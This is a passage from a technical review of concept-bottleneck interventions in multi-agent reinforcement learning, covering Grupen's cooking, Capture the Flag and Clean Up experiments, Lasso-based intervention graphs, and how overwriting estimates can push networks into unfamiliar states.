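In the teams that had learned to coordinate, Grupen overwrote the agents' estimates of the teammate concepts one at a time. For both cooks, the return fell only when the teammate's orientation was replaced. Grupen found this curious because he had expected coordination to depend on several kinds of information, and he checked that the return also fell with familiar orientation values.

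Orientation may matter because it shows what the teammate is doing. In one team, the cook who carried tomatoes mostly faced south, towards the counter where it picked them up, or east, towards the pot. Its partner could tell roughly from this direction alone whether the cook was collecting a tomato or adding one to the pot, and could time its trips for dishes accordingly. This explanation is only a guess, since Grupen reports how the return changed but not how the cooks' movements did. Overwriting position did no harm, but that doesn't prove the cooks ignored it, because other estimates may have contained the same information.

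Grupen then trained new policies in the basic kitchen without orientation as a concept, using the same range of λ values as before. When Grupen overwrote the new policies' teammate concepts one at a time, the important one was now whether the teammate was holding soup.

Overwriting a concept, such as the strategy concept in the game of tag, tests something different from retraining without it. Overwriting removes information that the finished policy's other weights were trained to use, while retraining lets every weight adapt to its absence.

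Delfosse and colleagues found that hiding the opponent from trained Pong agents reduced them to random play. But when they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, the new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. These agents had learned to hit steep shots that are hard for the opponent to reach, which they could do without seeing where it was. So the original agents depended on the opponent's position even though an agent can play Pong well without it.

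In the kitchen, the original cooks also estimated whether their teammate was holding soup, but overwriting that estimate did no harm. The retrained cooks depended on it. This suggests that knowing either the teammate's orientation or whether it is holding soup can support coordination, and that training tends to settle on one. One could easily have concluded from the overwriting experiment alone that cooks need to know each other's orientation to coordinate, or from the retraining experiment alone that orientation was unimportant.

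However, concept leakage could also explain this result. Agents trained without a useful concept can do better by storing the same information elsewhere, so the retrained cooks could have been getting their teammate's orientation from the soup estimate. Grupen's leakage test in Clean Up doesn't rule this out, because those agents had orientation as a concept. Replacing the soup estimate with its true value in the retrained cooks would help to settle the question.

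What the interventions can reveal therefore depends on which concepts the designer has listed. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method for choosing the list automatically. The researchers undertrained single agents so that the agents would make mistakes, then corrected a random selection of their concept estimates. After correction, agents with concepts chosen by the new method earned more reward than those with concepts chosen any other way. The advantage was 87 per cent in the grid worlds of MiniGrid and 40 per cent in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, but only 4 per cent in Pong and 0.5 per cent in Boxing.

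Grupen takes the cooks' reliance on a single signal as evidence that their coordination is brittle, and suggests that this is one reason agents trained together often fail with new partners. This is plausible, because a cook that watches its partner's orientation has learned what each direction means for that partner, and another cook may face the same way for a different reason. But the interventions don't test this explanation, because they remove the signal instead of changing the partner. A direct test would pair cooks from different training runs and check whether those that depend on one signal do worse than those that depend on several.

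### Finding cooks that do nothing

Grupen calls an agent *lazy* if its actions do nothing to increase the team's reward. The test for this is to overwrite the agent's estimates about itself, including its position and orientation. A cook that doesn't know where it is can hardly carry a tomato to a pot, so the team's return should fall if that cook was contributing.

Grupen describes three teams:

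| What the cooks were doing | Change in return after the intervention |
|---|---|
| Both contributed | Large fall |
| Only one was productive, and they shared a workspace | Small but noticeable fall |
| One never moved | None |

Grupen concludes that the size of the fall in team performance measures how lazy an agent is. This fits the two extreme cases well, although watching one episode would also reveal a cook that never moves. The small fall in the middle case is harder to interpret. If the unproductive cook was contributing nothing, overwriting its estimates should not have reduced the team's performance. The intervention may have made the cook wander about and get in its partner's way, in which case the fall would measure a new obstruction rather than the loss of a small contribution.

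A more direct way to measure a cook's contribution is to compare the team's return with and without that cook. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point to Shapley values for this, with credit divided among agents rather than concepts. They warn that the calculation can take a lot of computation, but two cooks have only four combinations: both, either one alone, and neither.

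For example, suppose a productive cook delivers 10 soups when alone, but only 9 when an idle cook is in the kitchen, because the idle cook sometimes blocks its path. The idle cook delivers none when alone. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds to an empty kitchen and what it adds to its partner's work, or ½ × (0 + (9 − 10)) = −0.5 soups. Now suppose overwriting the idle cook's estimates about itself makes it wander, so that the team delivers only 8 soups. Because output fell by 1 soup, the idle cook would appear to contribute a little under Grupen's test, even though its presence had reduced the team's output from 10 soups to 9.

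To measure the return without one of the cooks, the experimenter has to remove that cook from the kitchen, because a cook that stands still can block its partner's way. Even then, the remaining cook may do worse than one trained alone could, because it may never have learned to fetch the dishes if its partner always brought them.

An agent may be contributing to its team even if the team's return stays the same when an intervention overwrites the agent's concept estimates. Its partner may take over its work during the intervention. The agent may also be useful without using any information about itself. In a competitive game, for instance, an agent standing in a narrow corridor might help its team just by blocking opponents. Overwriting its estimate of its own position might not make it move, so its team would do as well as before, and the test would wrongly classify it as lazy.

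### A defender and an attacker in Capture the Flag

Grupen also used interventions to follow how strategies develop during training. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two agents, red and blue, each try to take the other's flag and carry it back to their own base. Agents can zap opponents to make them drop a flag, and can paint the floor to slow them down.

Grupen tested the agents at intervals as they trained against each other. At first the red team's return was zero with or without interventions. Around checkpoint 45 it became negative, apparently because the blue team had learned to capture the red flag. By checkpoint 55 the red team was earning positive reward, and Grupen examined which estimates its two agents now depended on:

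| Estimate overwritten | First red agent | Second red agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own orientation | Return fell | Return fell |
| Its teammate's orientation | No fall | Return fell |
| First blue agent's orientation | Return fell | Return fell |
| Second blue agent's orientation | No fall | Return fell |
| Red flag's position | Return fell | Return fell |
| Blue flag's position | No fall | Return fell |

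The first red agent depended on information about itself, one opponent and its own team's flag, so Grupen inferred that it was defending the base. The second depended on information about all the agents and both flags, which would suit an attacker that travels between the two bases. Their behaviour in a recorded game from the same checkpoint was consistent with these roles. The first agent stayed at the red base and held off a blue attacker, while the second took the flag from the blue base and brought it home past both opponents.

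The inference about the first agent is stronger, because an agent that doesn't need to know where the blue flag is can hardly be the one capturing it. The second agent's pattern is less specific. Its return falls after every intervention, which could mean that it is an attacker that has to keep track of everything, or that any unfamiliar input disrupts its behaviour. The red flag's position may also matter to an attacker mainly because it marks the base the attacker has to get back to.

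The red team's return can fall because it captures fewer flags or because it loses more of its own, so measuring the two separately would give a better test. Overwriting a defender's estimates should mostly increase flags lost, while overwriting an attacker's should mostly reduce flags captured. Grupen reports only the combined effect, for a single pair of red agents, and doesn't state how many episodes each result is based on.

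Counting how often each agent carries the blue flag is enough to show which one attacks, but the interventions also show what each agent responds to. Both blue agents were on the field, but the defender's performance depended on its estimate of only the one that attacked the red base. A recording of the defender standing near its flag would not easily reveal this.

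## Drawing a graph of intervention outcomes

In Capture the Flag, Grupen worked out two agents' roles from six interventions on each. Comparing results by eye gets harder with more agents and concepts, especially when each agent earns its own reward and an intervention on one can change the rewards of all the others. The second stage of Grupen's method therefore searches for interventions with related outcomes and draws them as a graph, where each node is an intervention and an *edge* is a line joining two of them.

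### From outcomes to edges

The experimenter overwrites every concept estimate of every agent, one at a time, and records each agent's average reward. The results form an *outcome matrix*, with one row per intervention and one column per agent. The columns can also hold other measurements, such as the distance between two agents.

She then tries to rebuild each row as a weighted sum of the other rows. Let x be the row she wants to rebuild, let Z hold all the other rows (each turned on its side to make a column), and let β be the list of weights, or coefficients, one for each row in Z. The method chooses the β that minimises

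‖x − Zβ‖₂² + α‖β‖₁.

The first term is the sum of the squared errors in the rebuilt row. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a penalty α that the experimenter sets. Moving a coefficient away from zero adds α per unit to the second term, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero if moving it would reduce the first term by less than that. This regression is called the *Lasso*. The method draws an edge between two interventions if either one's row has a non-zero coefficient when the other's is rebuilt. The coefficient may be negative, so an edge can also join interventions with opposite outcomes.

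Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the whole procedure, *Lasso neighbourhood selection*, in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) to find out which of many measured variables are directly related. An edge in their graphs means that two variables remain related even when the values of all the others are known. They assume many independent observations of every variable, whereas Grupen has one average reward per agent.

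### Two levers and a row of doors

Grupen illustrates the method with a game for two agents. The first room has a red lever and a blue lever, and the colour of the wall shows which one is correct. Agent 1 pulls a lever, then Agent 2 does, and each earns 1 point for choosing correctly. If both are correct, Agent 1 enters a second room alone, where a gold star marks which of K doors earns it another point. Agent 1 has two concept estimates, one for the lever and one for the door, while Agent 2 has only the lever estimate.

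Grupen assumes that an agent chooses at random when the experimenter overwrites the relevant estimate. The description leaves open whether Agent 2 still earns its point after Agent 1 has pulled the wrong lever. If it does, the average rewards are:

| Estimate overwritten | Agent 1, two doors | Agent 1, ten doors | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent 1's lever | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
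| Agent 1's door | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2's lever | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When Agent 1 guesses the lever, for instance, it earns half a point on average in the first room. It reaches the second room half the time and always picks the right door there, which adds another half point on average, for a total of 1.0.

With two doors, Grupen finds a strong edge between Agent 1's door and Agent 2's lever, and no edge from Agent 1's lever to either. Grupen concludes that Agent 1's choice of door relies heavily on Agent 2's choice of lever.

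The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Many Lasso programs first subtract each row's mean, which turns the row for Agent 1's lever from (1.0, 1.0) into (0, 0), the row for its door from (1.5, 1.0) into (0.25, −0.25), and the row for Agent 2's lever from (1.5, 0.5) into (0.5, −0.5). A row of zeros can't help to rebuild anything, so Agent 1's lever gets no edges. To rebuild the row for Agent 2's lever from the row for the door, the method minimises

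2(0.5 − 0.25β)² + α|β|.

Without a penalty, β is 2 and the fit is perfect. With a penalty of α = 0.2, β is 1.2, which still gives an edge, and the result is Grupen's graph.

With ten doors, the row for the door is (1.1, 1.0), or (0.05, −0.05) after subtracting the mean. Raising β from zero reduces the squared error by only 0.1 per unit, which is less than the penalty of 0.2, so β stays at zero and the edge disappears. But Agent 1 depends on Agent 2 as much as before, because it still reaches the doors only if Agent 2 pulls the blue lever. The edge appeared in the two-door game because a random guess between two doors and a random guess between two levers each reduced Agent 1's score by half a point.

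An edge therefore shows that outcomes are related, not that there is a causal link between the two estimates. Grupen describes the method in general in much the same way, but the conclusion about the doors is stronger. A missing edge is also poor evidence of independence, since the graph has no edge for Agent 1's own lever, even though that lever controls access to the doors just as Agent 2's does.

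The outcome matrix already shows the causal effect of one agent on the other, without a regression. Overwriting Agent 2's lever estimate lowers Agent 1's reward from 2.0 to 1.5, however many doors there are.

The edges also depend on how the experimenter prepares the rows. Instead of subtracting each row's mean, she could leave the rewards as they are, as in Grupen's formula, or subtract the undisturbed rewards (2.0, 1.0) so that each row lists the changes that the intervention caused. With α = 0.2 in every case, the edges are:

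| Preparation of the rows | Edges with two doors | Edges with ten doors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Door to each lever | Door to each lever |
| Subtract the row's mean | Door to Agent 2's lever | None |
| Subtract the undisturbed rewards | Agent 1's lever to the door and to Agent 2's lever | The same |

Subtracting the undisturbed rewards removes the edge that Grupen highlights, although it seems the most natural choice for studying the effects of interventions. Leaving the rewards as they are reproduces Grupen's two-door graph only if α is between 5 and 5.5. It can also produce a strong edge between two interventions that have no effect, because their rows are identical.

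Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend scaling all variables to the same variance, because otherwise the result depends on the units. In this game, scaling after subtracting the mean would bring back the edge for ten doors, but that edge would be an artifact of the scaling. Each row has only two numbers, so these steps turn it into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), unless both agents' rewards were equal. Any two such rows match perfectly, whatever the interventions did.

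### Agents 1, 2 and 4 in Clean Up

Grupen applied the method to Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone clears pollution from a river. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and 0.01 for cleaning. Grupen added the cleaning reward because agents took far longer to learn to clean without it. The reward is so small that an agent does much better by eating apples while others clean.

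A recorded game showed Agents 1 and 2 colliding rather than working together. The average outcomes had shown that, under intervention, their rewards were correlated, both stood idle for longer, and the distance between them shrank. From these averages alone, one could reasonably have concluded that the two coordinate their movements and need accurate estimates of each other.

In the graph of rewards, no edge involved Agent 1's estimates of Agent 2 or Agent 2's estimates of Agent 1. But a strong edge connected two of Agent 1's own estimates, the position of the nearest pollution and the orientation of Agent 4. The coefficients were non-zero in both directions, so the edge would also pass a stricter rule that requires both to be non-zero. *Neighborhood selection with application to social networks* (2017) describes this rule alongside the one Grupen uses.

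According to Grupen, Agent 1 exploits Agent 4's work. When Agent 4 runs to the river to clean it, apples appear in the patch it has left. Agent 1 uses its estimates of the pollution and of the direction Agent 4 is facing to decide when to run to that patch and eat the apples. If the experimenter overwrites either estimate, this routine breaks down and Agent 1 runs into Agent 2. The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 fall together because one gets in the other's way, even though neither relies on information about the other.

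The same edge appeared when Grupen replaced the rewards in the matrix with the number of steps each agent spent idle, and again with the distances between pairs of agents. This makes it less likely that the edge results only from how the game awards points. But the three measures provide weaker support than three separate experiments would, because a single collision can lower two agents' rewards, keep them idle and bring them close together.

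The story fits the recorded game, but the edge supports only a small part of it. Both estimates belong to Agent 1, so the edge means that Agent 1 fails in a similar way when either is replaced. That would also happen if the two estimates served unrelated purposes and Agent 1 wandered into Agent 2 whenever one of its estimates was replaced. The edge doesn't show that Agent 1 relies on Agent 4's cleaning. Agent 1 might need the pollution's location because it also does some cleaning, which the experimenter could check by counting how much each agent cleans.

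The missing edges between Agents 1 and 2 are weak evidence too. To find out whether Agent 1 relies on information about Agent 2, it is better to check whether Agent 1's reward fell in the row for that intervention. The effect of collisions could be tested separately by repeating the intervention on Agent 1 in a version of the game where agents can pass through each other. If Agent 2 then keeps its usual reward, collisions had lowered it in the original game.

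### Too few columns

A larger problem is that the matrix has many more rows than columns. If four agents each estimate the position and orientation of all four, along with the nearest pollution and the nearest apple, there are ten concepts per agent. The matrix then has 40 rows, one for each intervention, but only four columns of rewards. Four rows are normally enough to reproduce any other row exactly, even if the interventions are unrelated. The Lasso also normally gives non-zero coefficients to at most four of the other 39 rows, so it may leave out a row that is just as similar as those it includes.

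A graph can sometimes be estimated from fewer observations than variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report reasonably accurate graphs of several thousand variables from a few hundred observations, provided that each variable has few neighbours. But a few hundred is far more than four, and the rewards of agents who share a river are not independent observations. *Graph Signal Processing -- Part III* (2020), a tutorial on learning graphs from data, uses 3,000 simulated observations in its Lasso example.

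The graph also depends on the penalty, α. A common way to choose α is to try several values and keep the one that best predicts new data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that choosing the best penalty for prediction leads to the wrong graph, even when all the variables are independent except for one pair. As the numbers of variables and observations grow, the chance of picking the wrong neighbours for a member of that pair approaches 100 per cent, because this penalty includes unrelated variables. They instead use a larger penalty, chosen so that the method is unlikely to join parts of the graph that have no real connection. Grupen doesn't report the penalty used in Clean Up or say whether the edge remains at other values.

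The experimenter could get more columns by keeping the episodes separate instead of averaging them. If she runs every intervention on the same 500 random seeds, each seed gives one column per agent, or 2,000 columns for four agents. She would need to subtract each seed's undisturbed reward, since a lucky start would otherwise raise every row in that column. She could then redraw the graph using random halves of the seeds and several penalties, keeping only the edges that recur. This would guard against edges that appear by chance, but a stable edge would still mean only that two interventions have related outcomes.

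### Overwriting two estimates at once

A more direct test of a proposed dependence is to overwrite both estimates together. If two estimates contribute to reward independently, overwriting one should cost the same amount whether or not the other is intact. In the two-lever game, Agent 1's average rewards are:

| Estimates overwritten | Two doors | Ten doors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 2.0 |
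| Agent 1's door | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Agent 2's lever | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1.05 |

With two doors, overwriting the door estimate lowers Agent 1's score by 0.5 points if Agent 2's lever estimate is intact and by 0.25 if it is not. With ten doors, the drops are 0.9 and 0.45. The drop halves in both games because Agent 1 reaches the doors only half as often when Agent 2 guesses. So the joint test detects the dependence with any number of doors, whereas the edge appeared with some numbers of doors and not others. The test also detects the dependence that Grupen's graph left out. If the experimenter overwrites Agent 1's own lever estimate first, the drop from overwriting the door estimate halves in the same way.

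In Clean Up, the experimenter would overwrite Agent 1's estimates of the pollution and of Agent 4's orientation, first separately and then together, and measure how many fewer apples Agent 1 collects each time. If Agent 1 needs both estimates to time its runs, overwriting both should reduce its apples little more than overwriting one. If the estimates serve separate purposes, the reduction from overwriting both should roughly equal the sum of the separate reductions. If they duplicate each other, it should be larger than that sum. The test fails if overwriting one estimate already leaves Agent 1 with no apples, because overwriting the other can't reduce the number further. Overwriting the estimates at only a tenth of the time steps might avoid this.

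Joint interventions can also involve two agents. If Agent 1 watches Agent 4 because Agent 4 cleans, Agent 4's orientation should stop being useful to Agent 1 once Agent 4 stops cleaning. To test this, the experimenter could overwrite Agent 4's estimate of the nearest pollution, so that it no longer finds its way to the river, and have the simulator clear the pollution at the usual rate so that apples keep growing. Overwriting Agent 1's estimate of Agent 4's orientation should now reduce Agent 1's performance much less than before. If performance falls just as much, Agent 1 was using the orientation for something else, or the estimate was leaking other information.

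Neuroscientists have used joint interventions for similar reasons. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, damaged every node and link of a small network that plays an arcade game, and compared damaging one element at a time with damaging several at once. They were concerned that functions often come from groups of interacting elements, which are hard to untangle with single interventions. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies the same kind of analysis to stroke patients, whose injuries often affect several brain regions together, and measures both each region's contribution and the interactions between regions.

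Forty interventions form 780 pairs, so testing each pair for 500 episodes would take 390,000 in total. Grupen's graph could help decide which pairs to test first, although the two-lever game shows that it can miss a pair that matters.

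## When the replaced value is one the agent has never met

Replacing a concept estimate can lower an agent's return even if the agent never used the concept. Training shapes the action head's responses only to the inputs that come up in training, so its response to a different sort of input may be arbitrary.

A single hidden unit can cause this. Suppose one unit in a cook's action head outputs the teammate's estimated column minus 9, or zero if that is negative, and that its output adds to the score for "stay put". The kitchen has nine columns, so the unit outputs zero throughout training. Small changes to its weights therefore don't affect the loss, and training leaves them at their random initial values. If the experimenter replaces the estimate with column 20, the unit outputs 11 and the cook may stand still for the whole episode. The effect on return would be very large, even though the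 cook would have acted the same way in a normal game without any estimate of the column.

### Unfamiliar values, combinations and states

The value "column 20" never occurs. Milder examples are an average that falls between the two columns where a teammate usually stands, and even odds given to an action head that has only received confident estimates.

A familiar value can also form an impossible combination with the other estimates. Two cooks can't stand in the same cell. If the experimenter fixes the first cook's estimate of its teammate at column 3, row 2, and the first cook then walks to that cell, the action head receives two identical positions, a combination that never occurs in training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out the same problem in models that classify images. Correcting one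 concept but not related ones can produce a list of concepts unlike any in training, so the prediction may get worse even though the list has become more accurate.

An agent can also meet unfamiliar inputs later in the episode, because a changed action leads to states it has rarely visited. Consider a version of the traffic-light game in which an agent that goes on red loses 3 points and is stranded in the junction, but the episode continues. An agent that learned early to stop at red has had little practice at driving out, so it stays in the junction until the episode ends. If the experimenter replaces its estimate with "green" at only the first of the ten steps, this agent loses 3.75 points on average, as in the original game. A second agent treats the lights in the same way but has practised driving out, which takes it one step. It loses ½ × (3 + 0.5) = 1.75 points on average, because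 it misses one step instead of nine. The difference of 2 points comes from the first agent's lack of practice at driving out.

The agent reaches unfamiliar states only after the intervention has changed an action, so these states can't produce an effect on their own, but they can make a small dependence look large. If the first changed action was itself a response to an unfamiliar value or combination, everything that follows from it is misleading too.

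### Grupen's check with familiar orientations

Grupen found that agents that coordinated in a cooking task did worse when he overwrote their estimates of the teammate's orientation. To test whether unfamiliar inputs caused this, he took the average logits for the direction the teammate faced most often, recorded over 100 episodes on each of five random seeds. He then rearranged them into equally confident estimates of the other three directions.

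The partner of the cook who carries tomatoes has to estimate that cook's usual directions accurately to keep the concept loss low, so the partner's action head often receives a confident "south" or "east" but seldom a confident "north" or "west". Grupen replaced the estimate with each of the four directions in turn. The return fell whether the direction was common or rare, and he concludes that the cooks really do rely on orientation.

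The check rules out the explanation that the return fell only because the action head had never received such a value, since a confident "south" should then have done no harm. The interventions on the other teammate concepts also count against this explanation. Overwriting the teammate's position, probably with zero, must also have given the action head some odd inputs, yet the return held up. So these cooks didn't fail at every strange input, although their action heads might still have been unusually sensitive to strange orientations.

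A familiar orientation can still clash with the cook's other estimates. When the teammate is standing at the pot with a tomato, it normally faces east, so "south" conflicts with the cook's estimates of where it is and what it is holding. A definite direction may also be unusual when the teammate is out of sight, because the cook's estimates of position and direction are then probably both vague. The intervention gives the action head a vague position and a definite direction. Grupen's check doesn't test how the action head responds to such combinations.

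He also kept the orientation fixed, whereas a real teammate turns every few steps. Grupen's agents have no memory, so the action head can't detect that the value has stayed the same for too long. But a cook that waits for its teammate to turn east before fetching a dish might wait for the rest of the episode, leaving a finished soup in the pot. This situation may rarely occur in training. The fall in return would then reflect a real dependence on orientation, but its size would depend partly on how the cook behaves in that situation.

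### Why familiar values make unfamiliar combinations

Clashes of this kind are hard to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that replacing part of a network's normal internal state with the same part of another normal state can nearly always produce a state outside the normal range.

Their simplest example has two coordinates, which could be two concept estimates. Suppose the network's normal states fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one state, c + u, with the second coordinate of another, c + v, gives the state c + (u₁, v₂), whose squared distance from the centre is u₁² + v₂². If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), the two original states are on the right and top edges of the disc, and the new state is r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent further out than the edge.

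The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. If two points are chosen at random from the disc, the swap lands outside it about 9.5 per cent of the time.

Their general theorem is that every swap is safe only if the normal states include every combination of the values that each coordinate takes. If every swap is safe, any such combination can be reached by starting from a normal state with the right first value and swapping in each remaining value from a normal state that has it. Each swap leads to another normal state, so the final combination must also be normal. A concept layer fails this condition if even one combination is impossible, such as two cooks in one cell. Marginal draws, which ignore the current step, are swaps of this kind, so enough of them will produce an impossible combination.

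Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods push language models from their normal states. One adds the average difference between two conditions to the model's activations. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rebuilds the activations from a small number of learned features. The third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns a new set of coordinates in which a variable has its own directions, then swaps values along those directions. For each method, they computed the *earth mover's distance* between altered and normal states, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must be moved to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of normal states. The researchers add that this doesn't make the methods' findings wrong.

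### Harmless and harmful differences

An unfamiliar value does no harm if the rest of the network responds to it as it would to a familiar one. Suppose the traffic-light agent's estimate is always 0.01 or 0.99, and the action head outputs "go" whenever the estimate is above 0.5. The value 0.7 has never occurred, but the head gives the same output for it as for 0.99. Grant and colleagues call such differences harmless, but only for claims about the network's output. A claim about the layers between the estimate and the output could still be wrong.

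They call a difference *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is normally inactive. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units, whose outputs are added to give a score. A positive score means class A. The normal inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B. The third hidden unit outputs zero for all four.

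To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both B inputs now get a positive score. The second gets its score of 0.25 from a unit that also responds to a normal A, but the first gets its entire score of 0.5 from the third unit, which plays no part in recognising real members of class A. The positive scores are therefore not good evidence that the network uses this difference to recognise class A.

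Grant and colleagues then moved the altered input to the nearest point between the two normal A inputs. The score was no longer positive, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the unfamiliar input. But both altered inputs move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the correction also removes the effect that worked through an ordinary unit. The network doesn't classify that point as A, even though it is halfway between two members of class A, so an average of normal states can be as unfamiliar as the state it was meant to correct.

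An experimenter can also miss a harmful difference if it doesn't show up in the situations they test. In an extended version of the example, the altered input produces class A in some contexts and a third class in others, including contexts that would never produce the third class on their own. Similarly, an intervention might leave a cook's behaviour unchanged in one kitchen and ruin it in another. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in a range of contexts and reporting how far they push the network from its normal states.

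For a concept bottleneck policy, the experimenter can also look for hidden pathways by recording which units in the action head are active during undisturbed games, then checking whether the intervention activates any others. This would take little work for Grupen's action heads, which have only two layers. In the nine-column kitchen, this check would reveal the faulty unit. It would miss an unusual combination of units that were all active in undisturbed games, unless she also recorded which units are active together.

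### A dispute over patched subspaces

Hidden pathways are a greater risk when researchers search for an effective intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that methods such as DAS can find a direction that seems to control a network's output even though the network doesn't normally use it.

One example is a network with three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit has no influence on the output and the second is always zero, so all the information about x travels through the third.

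Suppose a researcher replaces the average of the first two units with its value for another input, but leaves the difference between them unchanged. For an input of 3, the units hold (3, 0, 3), and the average of the first two is 1.5. For an input of 7, the average is 3.5. Raising the average to 3.5 while keeping the difference at 3 gives (5, 2, 3), so the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7. The replacement works this way for any pair of inputs. The researcher appears to have found where the network stores and uses x, but the output normally comes only from the third unit, which the replacement left unchanged.

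In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the definition can reject good explanations. They also argue that the illusions reported in real models resulted from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. They dispute whether the definition identifies a real fault and whether that fault has misled anyone in practice, but they don't challenge the arithmetic of cases like the three-unit network.

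An experimenter who overwrites a named entry in a concept layer is less exposed to this problem, because training fixes the entry before she starts, so she doesn't search for a direction that gives the result she expects. But if she tried hundreds of replacement values and reported the one with the largest effect, that effect might well come from a hidden pathway.

### Taking values from similar moments

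The obvious remedy is a conditional draw, which copies the estimate from a recorded moment when the agent's other estimates were similar. This largely avoids unfamiliar values and combinations, but the copied value still carries any information about the true value that can be inferred from the other estimates.

Close matches also become scarce as the number of concepts grows. If ten other estimates must each fall in the same third of their range as the current value, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. Half a million recorded steps would supply about eight moments per combination if they were spread evenly, but steps from real games are spread very unevenly. Once the intervention has led a cook into an unusual situation, there may be no match at all.

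For the cooks, copying a whole group of estimates is a useful compromise. The experimenter copies the teammate's position, orientation and held item together from one recorded moment, so that they agree with each other. If she copies a run of consecutive moments, the imaginary teammate also moves and turns at a normal pace. She can discard any run that would put the teammate in the same cell as the cook. The copied teammate is still unrelated to the real one, as a test of coordination requires. The copied estimates may still contradict the state of the pot, for example if the teammate appears to pour soup from an empty pot.

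None of these methods removes the conflict. If two estimates always agree in normal games, the experimenter can't make one uninformative without making them disagree, which gives the agent an unfamiliar combination. She has to decide whether leaving information in the estimate or using an unfamiliar combination would do more damage to the claim she wants to test.

### Measuring the distance from normal

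The experimenter can allow unfamiliar inputs and measure how unfamiliar they are. She computes the distance from each altered list of estimates to the nearest list in the recorded games, and compares it with the usual distance between lists from separate undisturbed games. She then checks whether the agent's actions change as often when the altered list is within the usual range as when it is farther away. If nearly all the changes occur when it is farther away, unfamiliarity is the more likely explanation.

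The scale of each concept matters a great deal. Changing "the teammate is holding soup" from 0 to 1 moves the list by a distance of 1, no more than a single step across the kitchen, so the change could create an impossible situation and still look normal. Rescaling every concept to the same spread would help, but a distance still can't show which combinations are impossible. Grant and colleagues stress that keeping the distance small reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways.

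They also propose a test based on the network's response. The test estimates the range of normal states around the altered one from its nearest neighbours, and finds the part of the alteration that lies outside that range. It then adds this part to many normal states. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the part was probably harmless. An experimenter could run the test on an action head in seconds, because it needs no new games. The method is approximate, and it can miss responses in situations outside the test set.

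When a computer learns the intervention, as in DAS, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search called the *counterfactual latent loss*. The penalty grows as the altered state gets further from the average of normal states that have the intended values. If the intervention is meant to produce "pot full, teammate facing east", that average comes from moments when both were true. The weights of the network under study stay frozen, so the penalty changes only the intervention.

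In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance from normal states without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, interventions trained with this penalty alone had an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both were more than 99 per cent accurate. Across 30 training runs on one group of classes, the interventions that stayed closer to normal states tended to work better when tested on another group.

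The penalty needs examples of the intended combination. The original data contained few, so the researchers had to generate extra text for the language model. The penalty can't be used for an impossible combination, because no examples exist. The targets are also averages, so they can have the same fault as the midpoint between the two members of class A. A concept layer has no direction to learn, so the only way to bring an altered list of estimates closer to normal would be to change the other estimates too. The result would then no longer show the effect of one concept.

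### When the agent reaches unfamiliar states

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, the agent can reach unfamiliar states later in the episode. The experimenter can limit this by overwriting the estimate for only one step at a time, at random points in otherwise normal games. She can then check whether the action changes while the observation and the other estimates are still normal. She can repeat the test for two steps, five steps and so on. A performance loss that is small for one step but grows rapidly with more steps suggests that much of the full effect comes from the states the agent reaches.

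In unfamiliar states, the network's estimates of concepts the experimenter hasn't replaced may also be wrong. She can measure how much return these errors lose by replacing those estimates with true values from the simulator. If this recovers most of the lost return, the action head could handle the new situation but had been receiving wrong estimates. The comparison is harder to interpret if the other estimates normally leak information, because replacing them also removes the leak.

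This repair may fail altogether in an agent with a residual path. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in image classifiers trained on normal images. The researchers added specks of noise to the test images, then corrected the models' concept estimates. With every concept corrected, a strict concept bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Models that let additional information past the named concepts still did worse on the noisy images, because the noise had also distorted that information and correcting the concepts didn't fix it. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

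Something similar could happen to a cook that enters a part of the kitchen it has never seen. The unlabelled numbers in its residual path might be meaningless there, and correcting its named estimates would not fix them. Leakage poisoning might also help explain why correction failed for Zabounidis and colleagues' robots with a residual path, although those robots lacked two important concepts, which could be another reason.

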